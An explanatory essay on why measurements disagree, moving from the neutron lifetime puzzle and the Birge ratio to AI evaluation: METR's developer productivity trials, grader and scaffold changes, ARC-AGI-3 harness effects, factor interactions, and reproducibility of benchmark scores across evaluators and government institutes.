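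Two ways of measuring the neutron's lifetime give different results. Outside an atomic nucleus, a neutron lasts about 15 minutes on average and normally decays into a proton, an electron and an antineutrino. Some physicists trap very slow neutrons in a "bottle" and count how many survive after various times. Others send a beam of neutrons through a detector and count the decay products, usually protons. *Neutron lifetime puzzle and Dicke coherence in spontaneous decays* (Silagadze, 2026) gives averages of 878.4 ± 0.5 seconds for bottles and 888.0 ± 2.0 seconds for beams.

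To turn a count of protons into a lifetime, a physicist has to assume that practically every decay produces a proton. Suppose instead that neutrons decay into protons at a rate λₚ and into something the detector misses at a rate λₓ. Then

bottle lifetime = 1/(λₚ + λₓ), and beam lifetime = 1/λₚ.

In 2018 Bartosz Fornal and Benjamín Grinstein proposed that neutrons decay into unknown "dark" particles about 1% of the time, as *Bulk viscosity from neutron decays to dark baryons in neutron star matter* (2025) recounts. The beam lifetime would then be longer than the bottle lifetime, and both values could be exactly right. The missing share of decays would be 1 − 878.4/888.0, or about 1.1%.

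Bottle and beam experiments measure distinct quantities even in accepted physics, because a neutron can decay into a hydrogen atom and an antineutrino, which leaves no free proton to count. But Silagadze points out that this decay is expected to be far too rare for the difference between the two quantities to explain the gap.

The evidence now counts against a 1% dark decay. If the missing decays produce neither protons nor electrons, beam experiments that count electrons should also give the long lifetime, because ordinary decay produces one electron for every proton. An experiment at J-PARC, an accelerator centre in Japan, counted electrons and obtained about 877 seconds, close to the bottle value, but its uncertainty of roughly four seconds is too large to settle the matter. Theory also relates the rate of ordinary decay to a number that physicists measure separately. The best value of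 that number favours the bottle lifetime, which suggests that ordinary decay accounts for nearly all the losses in a bottle. *Bulk viscosity from neutron decays to dark baryons in neutron star matter* still allows for rarer dark decays.

*Big Bang For Your Helium Buck* (2026) adds an estimate from outside the laboratory. The amount of helium that formed soon after the Big Bang depends on how long neutrons live, and it implies a lifetime of 873.0 ± 6.3 seconds. This agrees with the bottle measurements and is 2.4 standard uncertainties below the result from beam experiments that count protons.

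A method error is therefore more likely, but physicists have not established where it is. In bottles, neutrons can disappear at the walls, which would make the lifetime look too short. *A perfect crystal neutron loop cavity* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to change the shape of the trap so that neutrons hit the walls more or less often, then extrapolate to no collisions. Other traps avoid the walls by holding the neutrons with magnetic fields. Critics have also suggested faults in the older beam experiments, but Silagadze considers those suggestions refuted and the puzzle still open.

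### Measuring excess scatter

With more than two results, physicists often summarise their disagreement with the Birge ratio, named after the physicist Raymond Birge. For n independent results xᵢ with standard uncertainties uᵢ,

R = √(Q/(n − 1)), where Q = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²/uᵢ².

Here x̄ is the average of the results, weighted toward those with smaller uncertainties. If all the results measure the same quantity and their uncertainties are right, R should be close to 1.

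Three invented results of 10.0, 10.4 and 10.1, each with an uncertainty of 0.1, have an average of about 10.17. They lie 1.67, 2.33 and 0.67 uncertainties away from it. The squares of these distances add up to about 8.7. Halving that sum and taking the square root gives a Birge ratio of about 2.1. Chance alone would produce a ratio this high about once in 75 times.

Kumar calculates a ratio of 3.6 for the sixteen measurements of G that the international committee CODATA uses. Miller lists seven measurements of the proton radius in ordinary hydrogen made since 2017, and the formula gives about 1.9 for them. So although the best of these seven agrees with the muonic value, at least some of the others probably still contain errors.

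The simplest response is to multiply every uncertainty by the same factor. CODATA multiplies those for G by 3.9, which it chose so that no measurement lies more than two of the widened uncertainties from the recommended value. A random-effects model adds a separate source of scatter instead:

xᵢ = μ + δᵢ + εᵢ.

Here μ is the value common to all the results, εᵢ is the error that the stated uncertainty covers, and δᵢ is an extra deviation particular to each method or laboratory. The dark uncertainty, τ, is the standard deviation of the δᵢ. When the stated uncertainties all equal u, a simple estimate of τ² is the variance of the results minus u². In the invented example, that is 0.043 − 0.010 = 0.033, so τ is about 0.18.

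Both approaches increase the uncertainty of the average from 0.06 to 0.12 here, but they weight the results differently when the stated uncertainties are unequal. If one laboratory reported an uncertainty of 0.02 and another 0.1, multiplying both by the same factor would still give the more precise result 25 times the weight. Adding a dark uncertainty of 0.18 to each would give it only about 1.3 times the weight, because most of the scatter would be unrelated to stated precision.

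Three results give only a rough estimate of τ. In the invented example, its 95% interval runs from about 0.04 to 1.3. Dixson, Pintar and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem in *Titanic overconfidence*, with three methods of measuring the width of lines on a computer chip. The methods gave 12.9, 13.4 and 12.6 nanometres, with 95% intervals of ±0.2 or ±0.3 nanometres. A random-effects model gave a dark uncertainty of 0.5 nanometres, but anything from 0.2 to 1.3 was plausible. Widening the error bars only until the results pass a consistency test can leave them too narrow. These results passed with just 0.25 nanometres added to each standard uncertainty.

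Wider error bars show that laboratories disagree, but not why. The term δᵢ can stand for a fault in one laboratory's method or for a real difference between what that laboratory measured and what the others measured. The Birge ratio is 2.1 and the dark uncertainty is 0.18 whether the laboratory that reported 10.4 had a badly calibrated instrument or correctly measured a slightly different quantity.

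Widening the uncertainties can also make a new disagreement disappear. NIST's new measurements of G are highly unlikely given the earlier results and the stated uncertainties. When Kumar widened all the uncertainties to match the scatter of the earlier results, the probability of a discrepancy at least that large rose to about 38%. The wider uncertainties fairly reflect how much to trust any value of G, but they don't explain why two teams using the same balance disagreed.

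NIST's team added a dark uncertainty based on the scatter among its own datasets. The resulting total uncertainty was larger than BIPM's. Starts With a Bang quotes the team as saying that the larger total reflects "a more complete accounting of systematic limits" rather than worse measurement.

### Which explanation to suspect first

Physicists have often stated uncertainties that were too small. Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, compared old measurements and recommended values with later, more accurate ones and found a consistent bias towards underestimating error. In 1941, for example, Birge recommended a speed of light of 299,776 kilometres per second, with an uncertainty of 4. The modern value is about 16 higher.

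David Bailey (2017), in *Not Normal*, analysed some 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from physics, medicine and other fields. Disagreements of five standard uncertainties were up to 100,000 times as common as a normal distribution of errors would predict. A large gap between two results is therefore much weaker evidence of something new than that distribution implies. Because unrecognised errors are more common than new forces, it is sensible to suspect method error first.

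This presumption should weaken as searches for an error fail. For the Hubble constant, it was much stronger before the Webb telescope's images than it is now, at least where the suspected error is crowding. The presumption also comes mainly from measurements that researchers had already assigned to one quantity, often after decades of work on its definition. That record is therefore much better evidence of how often people underestimate their errors than of how often one name covers two quantities.

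When a quantity's name is loosely defined, a disagreement between methods may be more likely from the start to come from a second quantity than from a faulty method. Dixson and colleagues give the example of the width of a line on a chip. A real line can be wider at the bottom than at the top, so "linewidth" might mean the width at either level or an average. Microscopes image individual lines, while X-ray scattering averages over a larger area. If the methods respond to different widths, looking only for a faulty instrument could waste a lot of time.

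In the 1890s the physicist Lord Rayleigh found that nitrogen from the air was slightly denser than nitrogen he had made partly from ammonia. The obvious explanations were an impurity or a weighing error, but he also tried to make the difference larger. When he made the second gas entirely from ammonia, the difference grew from about 0.1% to 0.5%. Both densities were right, because the "nitrogen" from the air contained about 1% of a heavier gas that nobody had identified, which Rayleigh and the chemist William Ramsay named argon.

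## What is learned by changing one part of an AI test at a time?

In 2025 METR had two results about much the same AI that were hard to reconcile. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about one hour. But experienced programmers took longer to finish their work when METR let them use AI tools that mostly ran on this model or its predecessor.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which AI slowed developers down. Sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, in open-source projects (projects whose code is public) that they had worked on for an average of five years. After a developer described a task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for it. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Tasks took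 19% longer when AI was allowed, and at the end the developers still believed that AI had cut their working time by 20%.

The two results don't contradict each other, because an AI's success rate and a change in human working time are different quantities. Still, a tool that can do half of all hour-long tasks by itself ought to save someone time on tasks of about that length. Several things differed between the measurements, and any of them might explain why it didn't:

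| | Time horizon test | Developer trial |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | The model alone, in a scaffold | A developer who may use AI |
| Tasks | Mostly self-contained test tasks | Changes to large, mature projects |
| What counts as finished | Usually an automatic check | Code good enough for the project to accept |
| Human comparison | People timed on the test tasks | Developers who know the project well |
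| Result | Task length at 50% success | Percentage change in working time |

Becker and colleagues searched their own data for the cause of the slowdown. Of twenty possible reasons, they found evidence for five, evidence against six and no clear evidence on the other nine. For example, AI slowed developers more on tasks they knew well, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. But the researchers didn't randomly assign developers to familiar or unfamiliar tasks, so familiar tasks may have differed in other ways. They also warn that their subsets of the data are too small for firm conclusions. An experiment that changes one row of the table and holds the others fixed gives better evidence.

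### Changing only the grader

The grader is the easiest part of a test to change alone, because an evaluator can score the same piece of work twice. In August 2025 METR did this with 18 tasks from two of the projects in the trial. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each task in a simple scaffold. The first grader was a set of automatic tests, hidden from the agent, that the original developers had written for their own solutions. The agent passed all the tests in 38% of its runs, with a 95% interval of 19 points either way.

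For the second grading method, METR's staff read one submission for each of 15 tasks and judged whether the project could merge it into its official code without substantial further work. None of the 15 met this standard. Every submission had at least three of five kinds of fault: incorrect core behaviour, too few tests of its own, poor documentation, bad formatting, and other code quality problems.

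Only four of these submissions had passed the automatic tests, so changing the grader reversed four verdicts. The true mergeable share could also be well above zero. If 18% of the agent's submissions were good enough to merge, a sample of 15 would still contain none about one time in twenty. The details of the four cases are more persuasive than the count. All four lacked adequate tests and three had poor documentation, neither of which the automatic tests could detect. One passed even though it did not implement the core behaviour correctly.

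The experiment also helps to rule out another explanation in the table, that the trial's tasks were much harder for AI than METR's usual ones. If they were, the agent should have done badly on them even with automatic grading. Its 38% success rate on tasks averaging 1.3 hours is close to the 50% that its time horizon implies for one-hour tasks. Because the interval is so wide, this result excludes only a large difference in difficulty.

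How much of the developers' slowdown can the grader explain? METR's reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a submission that had passed the tests, and 42 minutes on average across all 15. Those figures imply about 48 minutes for the ones that failed. Writing the code from scratch took about 78 minutes, so on these estimates even a failed submission would have saved time. The stricter standard explains why the AI saved less time than a 38% success rate suggests, but it doesn't explain why work took longer. (The estimates are rough, and the reviewers made them with the original developer's solution in front of them. A developer without it would need longer to find the faults.)

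### Checking the second grader

Replacing a grading program with a person changes two things at once, because the person applies more criteria and is also inconsistent. If careful reviewers often reject good code, part of the gap between the two graders' results is the reviewers' error.

In March 2026 METR published a larger study that measured this inconsistency. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses automatic tests to grade solutions to 500 issues (reported bugs and requested changes) from open-source projects. Four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project's code, reviewed 296 solutions that five AI models had written for 95 issues in three projects. They also reviewed 47 human-written solutions that their projects had accepted years earlier. They were not told who or what had written any of the solutions.

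The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human solutions. All of these had once been good enough to merge, so METR treated 68% as the highest score a solver could expect from these reviewers and divided the AI models' acceptance rates by it. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would therefore get an adjusted score of 50%. Before the adjustment, the models' average score was 34.9 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests. The adjustment reduced the gap to 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. The maintainers would still not have merged about half of the AI solutions that passed the tests.

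The human solutions provide a known standard for checking the maintainers' reviews. They show that about ten of the original 35 points could come from the maintainers' inconsistency. The adjustment assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good AI code as often as good human code. It also relies on just 47 human solutions, and METR's standard error doesn't include the uncertainty from that small sample. The two published gaps imply average scores of about 58% from the tests and 23% from the maintainers. If the true acceptance rate for human solutions were anywhere from 55% to 81%, which is roughly its 95% interval, the adjusted gap would be between 16 and 30 points, so a gap very likely exists, though its size is uncertain.

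METR also checked its main analysis's assumption that maintainers would reject every solution that failed the automatic tests. Maintainers reviewed 31 failed solutions to 27 issues and found an acceptable solution to only one of the issues. The gap between test results and maintainers' judgments was about as large when METR counted a solution as successful if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, so the gap is not just due to pickiness about the last details.

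Neither study had the agent revise its work, whereas human developers usually get comments and try again. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models can't write mergeable code. The 24-point gap can't be compared directly with the earlier study's fall from 38% to zero, because a typical human solution changed about 17 lines of code in the SWE-bench sample and more than 500 in that study. METR has weaker evidence on whether the gap is larger for newer models.

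### A trial that changed by itself

METR also tried to change the AI in the developer trial while keeping the design the same. In the first trial, tasks took 19% longer with AI (interval from 2% to 39% longer). The second trial began in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported the raw results in February 2026. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

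METR calls its new data an unreliable signal, so the change from 19% longer to 18% shorter can't be confidently credited to better AI. The better AI had also changed who took part and what they worked on. More developers declined to join because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

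Randomisation doesn't fix this, because it balances only the tasks that developers submit. If they hold back the tasks on which AI helps most, the experiment gives an accurate estimate for the submitted tasks but underestimates how much AI helps with their work overall. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers even more selective. Some developers now ran several agents at once and did other work while they waited, so it was no longer clear how long they had spent on any one task.

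METR thinks it is likely that AI was speeding developers up by early 2026 and that the true effect is larger than its estimates. That seems right, since most of the known problems would make the estimates too low. But comparing the trials can't show how much of the 37-point change came from the tools. Restricting the comparison to the ten returning developers keeps the people the same, but it doesn't control for their choice of tasks or their pay.

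### Changing only the scaffold

Critics of METR's time horizons often suspect that its scaffolds hold models back, which would make the time horizons too short. METR mostly uses two simple scaffolds of its own, while AI companies have put far more work into commercial coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

In February 2026 METR reported a test of two of its scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. It compared ReAct with Claude Code using the model Claude Opus 4.5, and Triframe with Codex using GPT-5. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result and takes another. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before every step, several copies propose actions, and several more rate the proposals.

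METR used a bootstrap to check whether the differences were larger than chance would produce, redrawing the data at random many times and recalculating the result each time. Claude Code gave a longer time horizon than METR's own scaffold in 50.7% of the redrawn samples, about what you would expect if the two performed equally. Codex did so in 14.5%, which favors METR's scaffold but isn't statistically significant.

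A commercial scaffold might need a larger budget of tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write). Opus 4.5 had 8 million tokens with either scaffold, and its results with Claude Code still seemed to be rising at that limit. METR therefore ran Claude Code again with 32 million tokens, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed. METR didn't repeat this check for Codex or try the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had trained for Codex.

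These results make it unlikely that METR's choice of scaffold greatly shortens its time horizon estimates. A moderate advantage for one scaffold could still have gone unnoticed, because the estimates have wide uncertainty intervals. The commercial scaffolds may also have been at a disadvantage, since they are designed for users who check in on the work. For example, GPT-5 in Codex often ended its runs by offering further help, although there was no user to respond.

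Scaffolds have had a much larger effect on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple video games whose rules and goals an agent must work out by playing. The agent's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the benchmark's official scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest part of the record once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of deleting old material, used compaction, in which the model summarises a long history and continues from the summary. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

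OpenAI turned on both retained reasoning and compaction in the final comparison and did not report a separate score for each. The experiment therefore shows that memory handling affects the score, but not whether retained reasoning, compaction or the combination caused the 25-point difference.

ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, later tested both approaches itself. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it reports a best score for the model of 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on a "Provider Adapter" harness, which preserves the model's reasoning and uses compaction. The model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the standard harness and 100% on the adapted one, according to ARC Prize results quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

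On the games GPT-6 Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter, so a larger budget doesn't explain the gap. It presumably used fewer tokens because it didn't have to work out each game from scratch.

METR's null result and ARC Prize's gap of 37 points are compatible. Going by METR's descriptions, the scaffolds it compared differ mostly in how they plan and how elaborately they instruct the model. The two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses differ in what the model can remember, and in those games almost all useful information comes from earlier moves. An evaluator therefore can't measure the effect of the scaffold on one benchmark and subtract it from scores on another.

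### When the effect of one factor depends on another

Changing one factor shows its effect only at the settings chosen for everything else. Suppose an evaluator tests two invented models in two scaffolds:

| | Scaffold A | Scaffold B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 70% | 56% | 63% |
| Model Y | 50% | 64% | 57% |
| Average | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Moving from scaffold A to scaffold B lowers model X's score by 14 points and raises model Y's by 14, which turns X's 20-point lead into an 8-point lead for Y. The two changes cancel in the average, so a reader who saw only the bottom row would wrongly conclude that the choice of scaffold makes no difference.

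This is an interaction, a case in which the effect of changing one factor depends on the setting of another. In a two-by-two table, its size is the difference between the two effects:

interaction = (70 − 56) − (50 − 64) = 28 points.

If there were no interaction, any three of the four scores would determine the fourth. X scores 14 points lower in scaffold B than in A, so an evaluator who knew this and had tested Y only in A would expect the same drop and predict 36% for Y in B, but Y scores 64%.

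Interactions are also harder to detect than average effects. If each score is based on 100 separate items, its standard error is about 5 points. The average effect of switching scaffolds also has a standard error of about 5 points, but the interaction has one of about 10 because it combines all four scores at full weight. A test large enough to show whether a scaffold helps on average may therefore be too small to show whether it helps some models and harms others.

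The effect of a real scaffold sometimes depends on the model. In preliminary measurements, METR found that Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 did better with Triframe. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues looked for such effects in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which has results for 18 models on several benchmarks, often in more than one scaffold. On GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants, switching from a general scaffold to a more specialised one improved some models' results and worsened others'. But on ScienceAgentBench, a specialised scaffold made every model more accurate and cheaper to run.

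They measured changes in rankings using Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of models. It is 1 if all the pairs keep their order in the second scaffold, −1 if all of them reverse, and 0 if half do. Without ties, the share of pairs that keep their order is (1 + τ)/2, so the τ of 0.17 on GAIA means that only about 58% did, little better than chance. Gundlach and colleagues found that rankings on the SciCode benchmark mostly survived a change of scaffold, while switching between one pair of scaffolds on CORE-Bench Hard tended to reverse them. Some of this reordering must be noise, since models with close scores can swap places when an evaluator repeats the same test.

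ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra contain an interaction between the harness and reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Going from low to maximum effort adds 45 points on the standard harness and less than one point on the adapter. Someone who tested only one of them would not see that the effect of effort depends on which is used.

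Part of this contrast comes from the scale, because a score of 98% can't rise by 45 points. Comparing odds, the score divided by its distance from 100%, roughly allows for this ceiling. More effort multiplies the odds by about 8 on the standard harness and by about 1.4 on the adapter. Effort therefore still helps more on the standard harness, although scores this close to the ceiling leave little room to measure the difference. A plausible reason is that a model that forgets its reasoning has to repeat it at every move, so thinking harder each time helps more.

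When two estimates differ in more than one factor and those factors interact, the effect attributed to each factor can depend on the order in which they are changed. In the invented example, one evaluator might report 70% for model X in scaffold A and another 64% for model Y in scaffold B, a gap of six points. Switching the model first takes the score from 70% to 50%, and switching the scaffold then takes it to 64%, so the model accounts for a loss of 20 points. Switching the scaffold first takes the score from 70% to 56%, and switching the model then accounts for a gain of 8 points. Both calculations are correct, although model X is better in the first and model Y is better in the second.

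The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the attention given to GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%. That score looks especially dramatic beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which the older model got with the standard harness, so the comparison changes both the model and the harness. ARC Prize's *Results* lists both scores in one column without naming either harness.

Dividing the 92-point rise between the model and the harness requires a third score. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, so changing the model first attributes 55 points to the model and 37 to the harness. Changing the harness first requires a score for GPT-5.6 Sol with the adapter on the same games. The nearest substitute is OpenAI's 38.3%, which comes from the easier public games and OpenAI's own version of the harness. Using it would attribute about 62 points to the model and 31 to the harness.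 The division depends on the order, but the model contributed more either way, so the headline is overstated.

Testing every combination would avoid the problem, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Two models, two scaffolds, two graders and two budgets make sixteen. At ARC Prize, one run of GPT-6 Astra cost between about $17,000 and $50,000. It is cheaper to change one factor at a time and then test a few combinations where an interaction seems likely, such as each company's model in its own scaffold and in a rival's.

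### Which factors belong to the measurand

Changing one part of a test at a time can show which part causes a gap between scores. On part of SWE-bench Verified, swapping the grader while keeping the code fixed showed that the grader accounts for about 24 points. Whether those points are an error depends on what someone wants to claim with the score. If the claim is meant to hold regardless of a factor, that factor is a nuisance, and the evaluator should remove its effect or choose the setting that distorts the score least. If the claim is about performance under a particular setting, that setting is part of the quantity being measured, and removing its effect would produce the wrong number. The role of temperature in caesium clocks was ambiguous in the same way until the definition of the second specified a temperature.

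Some factors distort a score whatever claim it is used to support. When METR compared scaffolds, one change of scaffold produced suspiciously low scores on particular tasks, which led METR to find that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained stray spaces or line breaks. It rescored the runs. This was a method error because nobody wants a capability estimate to depend on stray whitespace.

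The memory settings of ARC-AGI-3 are a different case. OpenAI attributes much of GPT-5.6 Sol's confusion to the harness rather than to the model, and argues that evaluators should use the settings its customers use. ARC Prize knew what its harness withheld and kept the harness anyway. Its standard setup measures how models compare when all have the same minimal interface and must decide for themselves what to write down. ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. The adapter measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. ARC Prize now reports both scores with separate labels.

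Both positions are reasonable because they concern different claims. Someone deciding whether to use GPT-6 Astra for long tasks in OpenAI's own products should look at the 99.9% score, since those products retain reasoning. The 62.7% score is more useful to someone studying how well models manage with only their own notes. A score from the adapter would be a poor basis for ranking companies' models if only one company had an adapter. But the one-factor experiment shows that GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% score is not due to an inability to work out unfamiliar games.

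The choice of grader also depends on the claim. Automatic tests may be better for a claim about whether a model can work out how to fix a bug, since formatting has little to do with that. Documentation and readable code matter for a claim that AI can take over a maintainer's backlog, because they are part of the job. METR points out that its two projects have unusually high standards and that much software doesn't need to meet them. A small company building a prototype might find the test score closer to its own experience, but the maintainers of scikit-learn, one of the projects in the March study, would not.

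Gundlach and colleagues recommend choosing scaffolds according to the purpose of the test. An evaluator who wants to know how a model will perform in typical use should test it only with the scaffold that people will use. If the goal is to measure maximum capability, as when assessing whether the model could be dangerous, the evaluator should try several scaffolds and take the best result. Taking the best of several noisy scores overstates performance, as it does with training runs, so the evaluator should choose the scaffold on one set of tasks and report its score on another.

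Because of this dependence on the claim, a test's designers could answer any criticism by saying that they meant to measure performance with the problem included. That reply is harder to make if they stated the claim before they saw the results, and it fails if people use the score for something broader. METR gives the example of reading a SWE-bench score of 60% as meaning that a model can resolve 60% of real open-source issues. The benchmark may accurately measure success on its automatic tests, but anyone who cites it for that broader claim has to count the maintainers' gap as error.

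Neither of METR's grading studies varied whether agents received feedback. A single attempt without comments is the right way to test agents that work unattended, but not to test what an agent can produce with a reviewer, who could point out missing documentation in one sentence. To measure how much of the 24-point gap one round of review removes, researchers could give the same agents the maintainers' comments, let them try again, and have the same maintainers grade the results.

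## Do different evaluators get the same result from the same model?

Changing one part of a test is informative only if the score stays roughly the same when nothing changes. Metrologists use "repeatability" to mean how closely results agree when the same team repeats a measurement with the same setup, usually within a short time. They use "reproducibility" to mean how closely results agree when the team or the setup is different. NIST was testing reproducibility when it repeated, in Maryland, the French measurement of Newton's constant.

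Language models can give different answers to the same question because they usually choose each token partly at random. Epoch AI ran OpenAI's gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, on GPQA Diamond, a test of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Its average scores ranged from 74% to 80% under different prompts and sampling settings, but they varied by about as much when the setup stayed the same. Two evaluators who report 75% and 79% on this test may therefore differ only by chance.

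Results on individual tasks can be much less stable than the average. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, had two models attempt each of 79 hacking puzzles ten times. One model had a mix of successes and failures on 57% of the puzzles, and the other on 49%. Yet the uncertainty in the overall success rates hardly shrank after the fifth attempt.

### What has to stay the same

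A test of reproducibility needs a fixed target, and a model's name doesn't fix one. Evaluators have to pin at least the following:

- the weights, including any extra training and any quantisation (storing the weights less precisely to save memory)
- the version, since a company can update a model without renaming it
- the system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions, and the reasoning setting
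- the sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is
- the host, meaning the company, software and hardware that run the model
- the tools, the scaffold and the limit on tokens

Some tests include a second model that evaluators also need to hold fixed. In Tau2-Bench, for example, an agent helps a customer played by another model. *Rufus-Air* (2026) reports that evaluators use different models for the customer, and that this choice alone changes a score by up to 23.7 points.

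Published scores rarely come with all this information. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the evaluation. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) proposes a shared format for recording such settings, but most existing scores predate it.

### A comparison with published results

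In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models to find out whether benchmarks measure the concepts they are named after. They checked their scores against published results from HELM, a large benchmarking project. The two projects shared fourteen benchmarks but only three models.

The comparison used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two evaluators rank the models identically and −1 when one ranking reverses the other. Without ties, it is

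ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. With three models, ρ can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, and swapping two neighbours is enough to lower it from 1 to 0.5. The average was 0.74 on ten benchmarks and 0.25 on the other four, where scores depended heavily on the format of the answer.

The choice of benchmarks partly explains that contrast. Eight of the benchmarks required free-text answers that had to match a key exactly, and Desai and colleagues excluded four of these because they ranked the three models differently from HELM. The four free-text benchmarks they kept had HELM's order, apart from one tie. All ten retained benchmarks average 0.74, so the six multiple-choice ones must average only about 0.6. The scores themselves were closer than this suggests, typically differing by about 7 percentage points on the multiple-choice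 benchmarks and 25 on the four excluded ones.

This comparison was looser than a rerun. HELM showed each model some worked examples and used a temperature of 0, while Desai and colleagues showed none and used a temperature of 1. HELM also tested the base versions of Meta's Llama 2, while Desai and colleagues tested the versions trained for chat. On a benchmark for matching database records, the smaller Llama 2 scored 85% in HELM's test and 18% in the test by Desai and colleagues. Because the scores come from different versions of the model, the gap doesn't show that either evaluator made a mistake.

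The models' answers showed that the excluded benchmarks had real faults. For several of them, Desai and colleagues had kept HELM's 25-token limit, which was enough for models that had seen worked examples of short answers but too short for models that began with an explanation. In another benchmark, bAbI, the instructions were to reply with a single word, but the correct answer to 52 of its 1,000 questions was a two-step route such as "west north". A model that followed the instructions would get these questions wrong, and 47 models missed all 52.

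### Tests by several governments

In November 2024, the US, UK and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested the same open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B. International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives their scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions:

| Institute | GSM8K (% correct) | SQuAD 2.0 (F1 score, %) |
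|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

On GSM8K, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, but Singapore's score was 6.5 points lower than the US score. The institutes shared their code, read the model's answers together, and traced the differences to token limits and to how their software extracted the final answer. Correcting these reduced the gap to 0.2 points, so there was no need to explain it as a difference in the kind of mathematical ability measured.

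The UK's score was still 1.6 points below the US score. That gap is about twice the standard error of the difference, if the stated margins are standard errors. One possible reason for the gap is that the UK used different worked examples from the ones Singapore and the US both used.

The gaps on SQuAD 2.0 need a different explanation, because the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts. The US institute had the model reason before answering and spent extra time improving the instructions, while the other two gave basic instructions. The US score of 82.7% better estimates what the model can do with careful prompting, and the UK's 73.3% better estimates what someone gets from a plain request.

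The GSM8K result also has a weakness as evidence of reproducibility. The institutes looked for faults because their scores disagreed, so a fault that lowered all three equally would not have prompted a search. The institutes suggest in their report that evaluators register their methods before testing, which would at least make it harder to keep adjusting those methods until the results match.

Later exercises involved more countries, but not proportionally more measurements. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviews each institute's role in all three published exercises. In the second exercise, in February 2025, Singapore ran all the multilingual safety tests on its own platform and built the tools for analysing them. Kenya and Canada have no documented role in running models in any exercise, although both contributed translations and analysis.

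In the third exercise, in July 2025, British, Australian and EU evaluators each ran models on hacking puzzles. They began with a common baseline and varied settings such as temperature. Seah and colleagues report that higher temperatures hurt the model they call E but not the one they call F. *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that higher temperatures hurt F but not E. At least one of these accounts must have the labels wrong, so two publications can disagree even when they describe the same data.

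### Rerunning developers' scores

AI developers have an interest in reporting high scores. Epoch AI checked published GPQA Diamond scores for eight leading models against its own results. Seven of the published scores came from the developers, and one came from an outside evaluator whose result the developer endorsed. The published scores were about 0.7 points higher on average, and the largest gap was 2.8 points. None of the differences was statistically significant.

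This comparison is good evidence against large exaggerations on this benchmark, but it could have missed small ones. Epoch AI's standard errors were between 2 and 3.2 points, so a gap had to reach roughly 4 to 6 points to count as significant. Those standard errors also seem to include random variation from the choice of questions, so if the developers used the same 198 questions, a smaller gap should have counted as significant.

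Checks of whether different evaluators get the same result are rare. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in their collection had scores from only one party. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviewed 40 technical reports on open-weight models. Eight reran the rival models under a common setup, 22 copied at least some rival scores from elsewhere, and eight included at least one third-party evaluation.

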